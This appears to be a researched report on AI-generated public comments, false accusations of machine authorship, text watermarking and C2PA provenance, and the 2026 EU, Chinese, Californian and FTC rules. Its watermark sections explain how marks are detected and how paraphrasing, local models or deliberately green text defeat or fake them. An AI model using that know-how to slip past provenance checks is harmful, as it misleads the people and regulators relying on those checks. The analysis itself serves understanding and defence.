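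The district's staff were suspicious enough to contact about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the emails sent in their names, and two confirmed that they had sent one. Even if those five were typical, the sample is so small that the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

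It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. The district examined their language and metadata but reached no firm conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Canary Media that the company hadn't used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The three denials don't show that AI was used, because someone can put a stranger's name on a form letter without it.

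A smaller campaign targeted the Bay Area Air District, which was considering when to enforce its own rules on gas water heaters. A platform called Speak4, which also advertises its use of AI, sent board members 85 emails on behalf of a group organised by the Bay Area Council, a business association. Sierra Club (2026) reports that the *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent. One of those people, Anthony Clewis, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." CleanTechnica (2026) reports that state lawmakers urged the attorney general to investigate.

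The Bay Area district's staff later recommended delaying the rule by a year. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that Chevron had given the council about $150,000 during the quarter of the campaign against the rules. The council didn't answer questions about what the money was for. Sierra Club and DeSmog, which published Green's article, both campaign against fossil fuels, but the ten confirmed cases come from the *Chronicle*.

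### Genuine messages in a suspect batch

Green writes that concerned locals hadn't written or sent the Bay Area emails, although the *Chronicle* had confirmed this for only ten of the 85. Officials have drawn a similarly broad conclusion about the South Coast emails. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), associations of cities and counties said that a consultant "used AI tools to generate twenty thousand emails", and that "many" of the people contacted knew nothing about them. Three people had said they knew nothing about the emails, and two had confirmed their emails.

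Those two people are the closest thing to a documented case of genuine testimony dismissed as machine-made. They may have sent text that software drafted, but they meant to send it. If 40% of the senders were like them, about 8,000 of the 20,000 emails expressed the views of real residents. There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an official or company escaping scrutiny by blaming a chatbot for an authentic document. Such cases would be hard to find, however, because a complaint that an official successfully dismisses usually goes no further.

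Fortune (2026) reports that an anonymous artist posted part of a real Monet on X, said it was AI-generated and asked what made it worse than a real Monet. Commenters accepted the false label and criticised the painting's depth and colours, and one wrote more than 700 words on its shortcomings. For text, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites an experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them.

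Fake comments make it more reasonable to doubt a genuine one, because they raise the share of messages that are machine-written. Suppose an official who judges as well as the German lecturers thinks a chatbot wrote an email. If 5% of her mail is machine-written, there is only about an 8% chance that she is right. If half of it is, the chance is 62%.

People on the losing side of a decision can use the same doubt. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the South Coast rules, said CiviClick's role "calls into question the validity of the opposition". That opposition included people who spoke in person at the meeting. Plummer told Planning Magazine that more AI comments will make all comments less credible, and that new safeguards will discourage people from taking part.

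California has since passed a law about such campaigns (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). Under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rule-making, AI systems no longer count as members of the public. People may still use AI to help them comment, as long as they comment about as often as a person ordinarily would. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a person took part. If Clevinger is right that his company used no AI, that ban wouldn't cover the South Coast emails, even those sent without consent.

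Before the law passed, the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, warned that an agency could declare a real person to be an AI and leave out their comment. Oakland Privacy, another opponent, said officials would have no clear criteria for deciding. The law lets agencies use verification tools that AI companies must provide, but the committee describes these as tools for audio, images and video, so they would be little help with an email.

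### Whether readers are suspicious by default

Calling a genuine message fake serves a purpose only if people don't already suspect everything they read. Experiments on trust suggest that suspicion depends on the setting. Before their study of readers' cues, Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), which summarises the results, people trusted the hosts about as much when every profile carried an AI label as when every profile carried a human label. But when the two labels appeared together, people trusted the hosts with AI labels less.

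This loss of trust is called the Replicant Effect. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that researchers have also found it in chats, online dating and email. A regulator's inbox now also mixes human and machine writing, but the messages aren't labelled, so the reader distrusts whichever ones they happen to suspect of being machine-written.

People also lose trust in those who admit to using AI. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants (Dibia says more than 3,000). Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it fell even among people who liked technology, though by less. It fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. An honest writer who is falsely accused probably suffers this larger loss, because onlookers can't tell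 a false accusation from a true exposure. The writer can't avoid it through disclosure because there is no AI use to disclose.

Zhu and Molnar (2026) found no sign that people suspect AI unprompted. Molnar describes the work in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*. More than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated personal messages, such as an apology, and gave their impressions of the sender. Participants who were told that AI wrote the message thought the sender lazy and insincere, while those who believed a person wrote it found the same words genuine and thoughtful. A third group was told nothing about who wrote the message and was just as positive as the second. Even frequent AI users weren't more suspicious.

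A fourth group was told that the message could have come from either a person or a machine. The preprint *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that even this group formed impressions much closer to those of human messages than to those of AI messages. Almost half of the participants had used a chatbot to write to somebody in the previous two weeks, yet they seemed to underestimate how often other people did so.

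This is good evidence against the idea that readers now assume a machine wrote whatever they read. It doesn't show how often they would misjudge human writing, because all the messages came from a machine. The average could also hide a suspicious minority. If one reader in 20 had suspected AI and thought as badly of the sender as those who were told, the group's average would have fallen only a twentieth as far as theirs. With a few hundred people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a drop that small.

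A small minority of suspicious readers is enough to explain the accusations against public writing. Suppose one reader in 100 suspects a text and says so. A private email with one reader will probably draw no accusation, but an article with 1,000 readers will draw about ten. The other 990 readers say nothing, so anyone who reads the comments will think suspicion is common. Public readers may also be more suspicious to begin with, as reviewers of books about AI seem to be, and Molnar thinks people in academia may already be "hypervigilant".

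Like a personal message, a complaint to a regulator usually has few readers, and most of them probably trust it at first. But some may work for the organisation it accuses or have to defend a decision it criticises. Those readers have a motive to suggest that a machine wrote it, a suspicion that wouldn't have occurred to an ordinary reader.

### Judging the claim instead of its author

One way to protect genuine testimony is to stop asking who or what wrote it. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Mark Ramos argues that admissions staff should value a personal statement only for facts they can verify about what the applicant has done. Good prose was never a fair test, because some applicants could always pay an editor. Ramos thinks AI may even help applicants who have less money or write in a second language.

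The argument works well for allegations that someone can check. If an email says that a refinery released smoke on a certain night, an inspector can look at the monitoring records, even if a chatbot wrote every word. Repetition doesn't matter either. Many opponents of the South Coast rules said that homes would need costly upgrades before they could use electric appliances. Staff have to investigate that claim only once, whether one person makes it or 20,000 do.

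With leaked and official documents, readers also need to check whether the supposed source issued them. Black Dot Research's *Did the US Ambassador to Singapore ask businesses for “substantial financial contributions”* examined a letter that asked companies for money. Fraudsters often imitate official letters, but local reporting and comment from the embassy confirmed that this one was authentic. Studying its style would have been less useful, because embassy staff and fraudsters can both write letters with or without a chatbot. Suspecting that a machine wrote a leaked memo is therefore a poor reason to dismiss it. It is better to check whether the memo came from the organisation and whether what it describes took place.

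Some testimony contains little that anyone can check, such as a worker's account of a conversation that nobody else heard. Her account is evidence only if she was there, so an investigator needs to find and question her. Questioning her would test her memory and honesty, and would be worthwhile even if she had used a chatbot to improve the English in her account.

Judging content also takes more time when people can produce claims with little effort. A British service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object, ranks those grounds by likely impact and writes the letters. Each letter may raise a legitimate point, but a council that receives hundreds of different ones has to check them all. It could save time by ignoring any that look machine-written, but it would then also ignore residents who needed help to make a valid objection.

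Checking claims can't tell a board how many people hold an opinion. An email that says "I oppose this rule" contains nothing to verify except that its sender exists and opposes the rule. Ramos recognises this limit and makes an exception for fake customer reviews and coordinated manipulation on social media. For public comments, the board needs to know whether the named person agreed to the message, whoever wrote it. A resident who approves a chatbot's letter has expressed an opinion. Anthony Clewis hadn't approved the letter sent in his name, so it didn't express his opinion, and it still wouldn't have if a lobbyist had typed it by hand.

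Even 20,000 genuine emails would be a poor measure of public opinion. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so at most about 4% sent a message, and the campaign chose whom to contact. A random survey would be better, provided people, not AI agents, answered it. Still, the number of comments used to give some indication of how strongly people felt, because writing one took effort. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that AI can reduce that effort to zero, which leaves politicians unsure what matters to the public.

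Ignoring good writing can also be unfair. Molnar notes that some employers now give less weight to cover letters and more to recommendations and personal contacts. An applicant could once make up for a lack of contacts with a careful letter. Ramos may be right that AI helps people who write badly, but they gain little if employers respond by favouring people with connections.

Agencies could ask for different evidence depending on how they will use a message. An allegation can be anonymous if someone can check it, but a comment that counts towards a total must come from a real person. The South Coast district is considering human verification for all comments. Others suggest asking only for a postcode, which would deter fewer people but wouldn't stop a campaign that has a list of addresses. California's open-meetings law for local government lets people comment without giving their real name,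 and some would stay silent if they had to identify themselves. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback at Berkeley, suggests that agencies could verify people first and then let them comment anonymously. But people would have to trust the agency with their names, and those complaining about the agency itself have the least reason to trust it.

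## Laws and standards for marking machine-written text

An agency that receives an email can judge only its wording, but the company that runs a chatbot can watermark the text by hiding a statistical pattern in the wording as the chatbot generates it. Software can test for this pattern without judging style, so it could identify machine text with little risk to people who happen to write like a machine. The European Union now requires companies to mark the text their systems generate, and China and California have also passed labelling laws.

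### How a text watermark works

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the software combines a secret key with the tokens just before it, and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, equal in size in this example. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. If green and red tokens were equally likely to come next, a δ of 2 would raise the chance of a green one from 50% to 88%.

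To test a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. People who write without the model don't know the lists, so each of their tokens has an even chance of being green, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (G − γN) / √[γ(1 − γ)N]

where N is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. A text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If it contains 130, z is 30/7.07 = 4.24. On a bell curve, unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times.

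The bell curve only approximates the distribution of green-token counts. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that the count in unmarked text follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. An exact calculation puts the chance of 130 or more green tokens at about one in 75,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that z-scores give more false positives than predicted, and offers an exact test instead.

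### Setting the false-positive rate in advance

Developers can calculate a watermark's false-positive rate, but they can only estimate an ordinary detector's by testing it on human texts. Kirchenbauer's team counts a text as marked if its z-score is above 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers would produce about two false flags instead of 750.

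A watermark detector's false-positive rate also shouldn't depend on the writer's language background. The watermark's green list is chosen at random, so a plain word is no more likely to be on it than a rare one. Perplexity-based detectors, by contrast, flagged the TOEFL essays because plain English is predictable.

This argument fails if a text repeats itself too much. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) proves that the z-test keeps false positives at the intended rate, but only if no single context (the tokens that determine the lists) accounts for too much of the text. A repeated phrase has the same colours each time, so repeating it doesn't add new coin tosses. In an extreme case, a 200-token text might consist of 40 combinations of context and token, each used five times. The chance of 130 or more green tokens would then be about 4%. Someone who relies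 on stock phrases could face a higher risk of a false positive, unless the detector counts each combination only once.

The lists also need to keep changing. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that some later versions use one fixed green list for all text. A writer whose favourite words happened to be on that list could set off the detector repeatedly. Even with changing lists, the one in 90,000 figure is an average over all the keys a company might have drawn, so it is not guaranteed for every text. Anyone who worked out the lists could also write a mostly green text on purpose and attribute it to a chatbot.

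### Text that a watermark can't identify

A watermark works only when the model has more than one plausible next word. After "She boiled the kettle and made a cup of", a model may be almost certain to choose "tea". If "tea" is red and all the green tokens together have a 0.1% chance, a δ of 2 raises that to only 0.7%. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) also notes that a watermark can't shift near-certain choices. Predictable text therefore has a smaller excess of green tokens, so a detector needs a longer passage to find the watermark.

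| Share of tokens that are green | Tokens needed to reach z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 75% | 64 |
| 65% | 178 |
| 55% | 1,600 |

Rewriting weakens the mark too. If someone replaces half of the tokens in the text that has 130 green tokens, the expected green count falls to 115 and z falls to 2.1. About 2% of unmarked texts would score that high, which is too many for the score to serve as proof. Where the lists depend on the previous token, each replacement also changes the lists for the next token, so replacing about a quarter of the tokens can lower the score just as much.

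A marked passage can also appear in human writing. Suppose a critic writes an 800-token essay about chatbots and quotes a 200-token answer with 130 green tokens. Across the whole essay z is only 1.9, but a detector that tests each passage separately would flag the quotation. The flag would be correct for those 200 tokens, but a reader who saw only the flag could wrongly accuse the critic.

Some machine text never has a mark. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave out the watermark, because the software that picks each token adds it.

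Finding a mark is therefore much stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 20% chance that an essay is machine-written, and 60% of the machine-written essays she receives still have a detectable mark. If she finds one, she can be more than 99.9% sure that a model produced the marked text. If she finds none, the chance that the essay is machine-written falls only to 9%. Once students learn which tools leave no mark, perhaps only 10% of machine-written essays will have one, and finding none will lower her estimate only from 20% to 18%. A test that finds no watermark therefore does little to clear an honest student whom a style detector has flagged.

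### Signed provenance records

A company can instead attach a signed statement about where a text came from. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes a manifest containing statements about a file's origin and a digital signature that binds them to the file. If someone changes the text, the signature no longer matches.

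Images and PDFs have room for such a record, but a paragraph in an email doesn't. Version 2.4 of the standard includes three ways to embed one in text, according to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Web pages can hold the record in their code, structured files can hold it in a comment or header, and plain text can hold it as invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. C2PA also allows the record to be stored in a separate repository.

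Invisible characters don't survive retyping, and a program that cleans up unusual characters could delete them by accident. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that C2PA makes tampering evident but can't stop people from removing the provenance record. A missing record, like a missing watermark, therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

A valid signature shows who vouched for the text, not that its statements are true. An editing program could sign a record that someone typed every word of a chapter, even if the person was retyping a chatbot's text. The trusted time-stamp may be the most useful part for an accused writer, because it could have proved the date of a draft like Thélyson Orélien's. A new time-stamp can't help in the same way, because anyone writing today could have used a chatbot.

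### The rules in December 2026

The table compares what the main rules do for someone whose own writing gets an AI label or flag.

| Rule | Does it cover text? | Who bears the error? | Can the writer appeal? | Must anyone show accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 50 and the code of practice | Yes | Mostly the writer | To the company that applied the label | Yes, through the company's own tests |
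| China: labelling measures | Yes | The writer | The measures set out no procedure | No |
| California: AI Transparency Act | No duties for text | The writer | No route for text | Not for text |
| US: Workado order | Yes | The writer | No | Only to support advertising claims |

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output, including text, in a form that software can read. Organisations that use AI to generate or alter text, and publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, must disclose that they used AI. They don't have to disclose it if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

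Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the marking duty for systems already on the market by August. Companies had until 2 December to start marking the output of those systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so that grace period has just ended. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

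Under the editorial exception, a European newspaper can publish a model's article without a label if an editor has reviewed it. A novel such as *Shy Girl* wouldn't need a label either, since it isn't published to inform the public. Readers therefore can't assume that a human wrote an unlabelled text. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* reports that the guidelines on Article 50 also exempt standard editing, including spelling and grammar correction. The guidelines are more lenient than the literary agent who refused to represent any work that was "AI generated or enhanced".

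The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories of the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies whose models anyone can download, aren't on the list.

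Signatories to the code must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). The code acknowledges that the marks may be less reliable in text of this length than in very long text, so it lets companies restrict their watermark detectors for plain text to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. A university could therefore qualify to use a detector when the student it accuses does not. The student can still ask to see the result, since companies must give whoever ran the test a digitally signed copy on request.

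For now, a teacher who wants to check an essay for every kind of mark has to use each company's detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make these detectors work together. Combining them will save time, but each added test will still raise the chance of a false positive. If 95 companies each had a separate watermark with a false-positive rate of one in 90,000, the chance that at least one test would wrongly flag a human essay would be about one in 950.

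Companies must measure their error rates before releasing a system and regularly afterwards, using samples that vary in length and meaning. The code sets no maximum error rate, and companies can rely on their own tests until accepted benchmarks exist. The code also doesn't explicitly require them to test writing by people who use a second language. This omission matters more for what the code calls forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in unmarked content, than for watermarks. Bontcheva and colleagues write that forensic detection is "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's requirements. Their judgement covers images and sound as well as text, and it is harsher than audits of the best text detectors suggest.

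The code also lets companies keep a log of their systems' output and search it for a suspect passage. This search can also produce false positives. If a student asks a chatbot to fix the spelling in her essay, the chatbot returns almost entirely her own words, and a search would then find her essay in the log. A watermark is less likely to mislead in this case, because a model copying a text has few word choices for the watermark to shift.

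Someone whose writing is wrongly labelled can complain to the organisation that labelled it. Signatories must review well-supported reports of incorrect labels and correct any breach of the law without undue delay, but the code only encourages them to set up a channel for such reports. The code provides no independent appeal, and it doesn't govern what a school or publisher does after a detector finds a mark. A company may therefore have to fix a faulty detector without anyone having to reverse a decision based on its results.

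#### China

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add visible labels to certain kinds of output and hidden labels to the metadata of the files they generate. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Online platforms must check what people post and label it in one of three ways.

| What the platform finds | What the label tells readers |
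|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but a user declares AI use | It may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but visible labels or "other traces" of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

The third category is the main danger to human writers. The measures don't define the "other traces", so a platform could apparently rely on a style detector. They also set no limit on errors and don't require the platform to test the detector. If a platform checked a million human posts with a detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, it would publicly mark 5,000 human posts as suspected machine writing.

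Plain text is especially exposed to false labels because a typed or pasted post usually has no file metadata to check. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* reports that platforms must record their suspicion in the file's metadata. The next website to receive the file may therefore find an official-looking record based only on a guess.

It is less clear who can trigger the second label. Inside Privacy describes a user who "reports" content as AI-generated, which could include a hostile reader. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* takes the rule to cover people who disclose their own AI use. The second reading fits the measures better, since they require platforms to remind users to declare AI content they publish.

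China's labelling measures forbid anyone to harm others' lawful rights through improper labelling. A writer could cite this in a complaint, but the measures don't describe how to make one, who would decide it or how quickly the platform must respond. They also don't require the platform to show the writer which traces it found. Readers can't take a missing label as proof that a person wrote the text, because a service may supply output without a visible label to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

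#### California

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it does almost nothing about text. It covers providers with more than a million monthly users, and its definition of generative AI includes systems that write. However, it requires providers to offer a free checking tool only for "image, video, or audio content", and to embed hidden disclosures only in those media.

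An earlier version of the California bill would have required the tool to check text as well. The final version leaves out text, which avoids giving official support to unreliable detection but also means that a Californian accused of using a chatbot can't demand a test from the company that runs it. Such a test would have been weak evidence of innocence, since the tool only has to recognise the provider's own output.

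In August 2026 the legislature was considering SB 1000, which would amend the law to replace the detection tool with one for verifying disclosures, according to TechInformed.

#### The Workado order

The rules on marking apply to companies that generate text, but American consumer law can also reach companies that sell detectors. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of misleading customers about its AI Content Detector. Workado had advertised more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from generative AI programs (Federal Register, 2025). Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to the National Law Review.

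Workado had told customers that it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing. If so, the product had the same weakness as the Russian classifier that failed on unfamiliar sources, and customers had no way to know.

An accuracy figure such as the 53% doesn't show the false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts flagged as machine-written. If half of the test texts were human, the detector could have reached 53% by flagging 53% of machine texts and 47% of human ones, or by flagging 8% of machine texts and 2% of human ones.

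The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) reports. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement.

This is the only one of the four rules aimed directly at detectors that judge style, but it regulates their advertising rather than their accuracy. Workado could still sell a poor detector if it made no misleading claims about it. The order binds only Workado, though other companies now have reason to check their own claims. It also gives nothing to the people whose writing the software misjudged. The customer is usually a teacher or an editor, and the accused student or freelancer may never learn which detector was used.

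### Proving that one is human

A missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote a text. Requiring people to prove that they wrote their own text raises a privacy problem that marks on machine text mostly avoid. A watermark can identify the AI product without identifying its user, but proof of human writing has to come from the writer, and it is more convincing the more the writer reveals. A keystroke log, for example, can contain deleted opinions and the names of confidential sources.

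European and Californian rules give people who use AI some privacy protection. Under the EU code, companies may log only a system's output, and must let users control what is kept and for how long. Under California's law, the detection tool must withhold personal provenance data, so checking a picture shouldn't expose the person who made it. China's hidden labels include a content reference number. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) reports that a senior regulator, Yu Yonghe, listed "who generated it" among the questions that labelling should answer. The European and Californian protections don't cover people who have to hand over private drafts or typing records to show that they didn't use AI.

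Cryptographers have proposed credentials that would prove someone is a real person without revealing which one. These could help a regulator count genuine residents, if people trust the issuer. But the credentials can't show that the holder wrote a particular text, because a real person can paste in a chatbot's answer.

Even a voluntary system would put pressure on people who stay out of it. If most people who write unaided attached a signed record of their typing, a missing record would look suspicious, just as missing drafts do. A worker who reports an employer anonymously has good reason to leave the record out, but doing so would make the report look more like machine writing.
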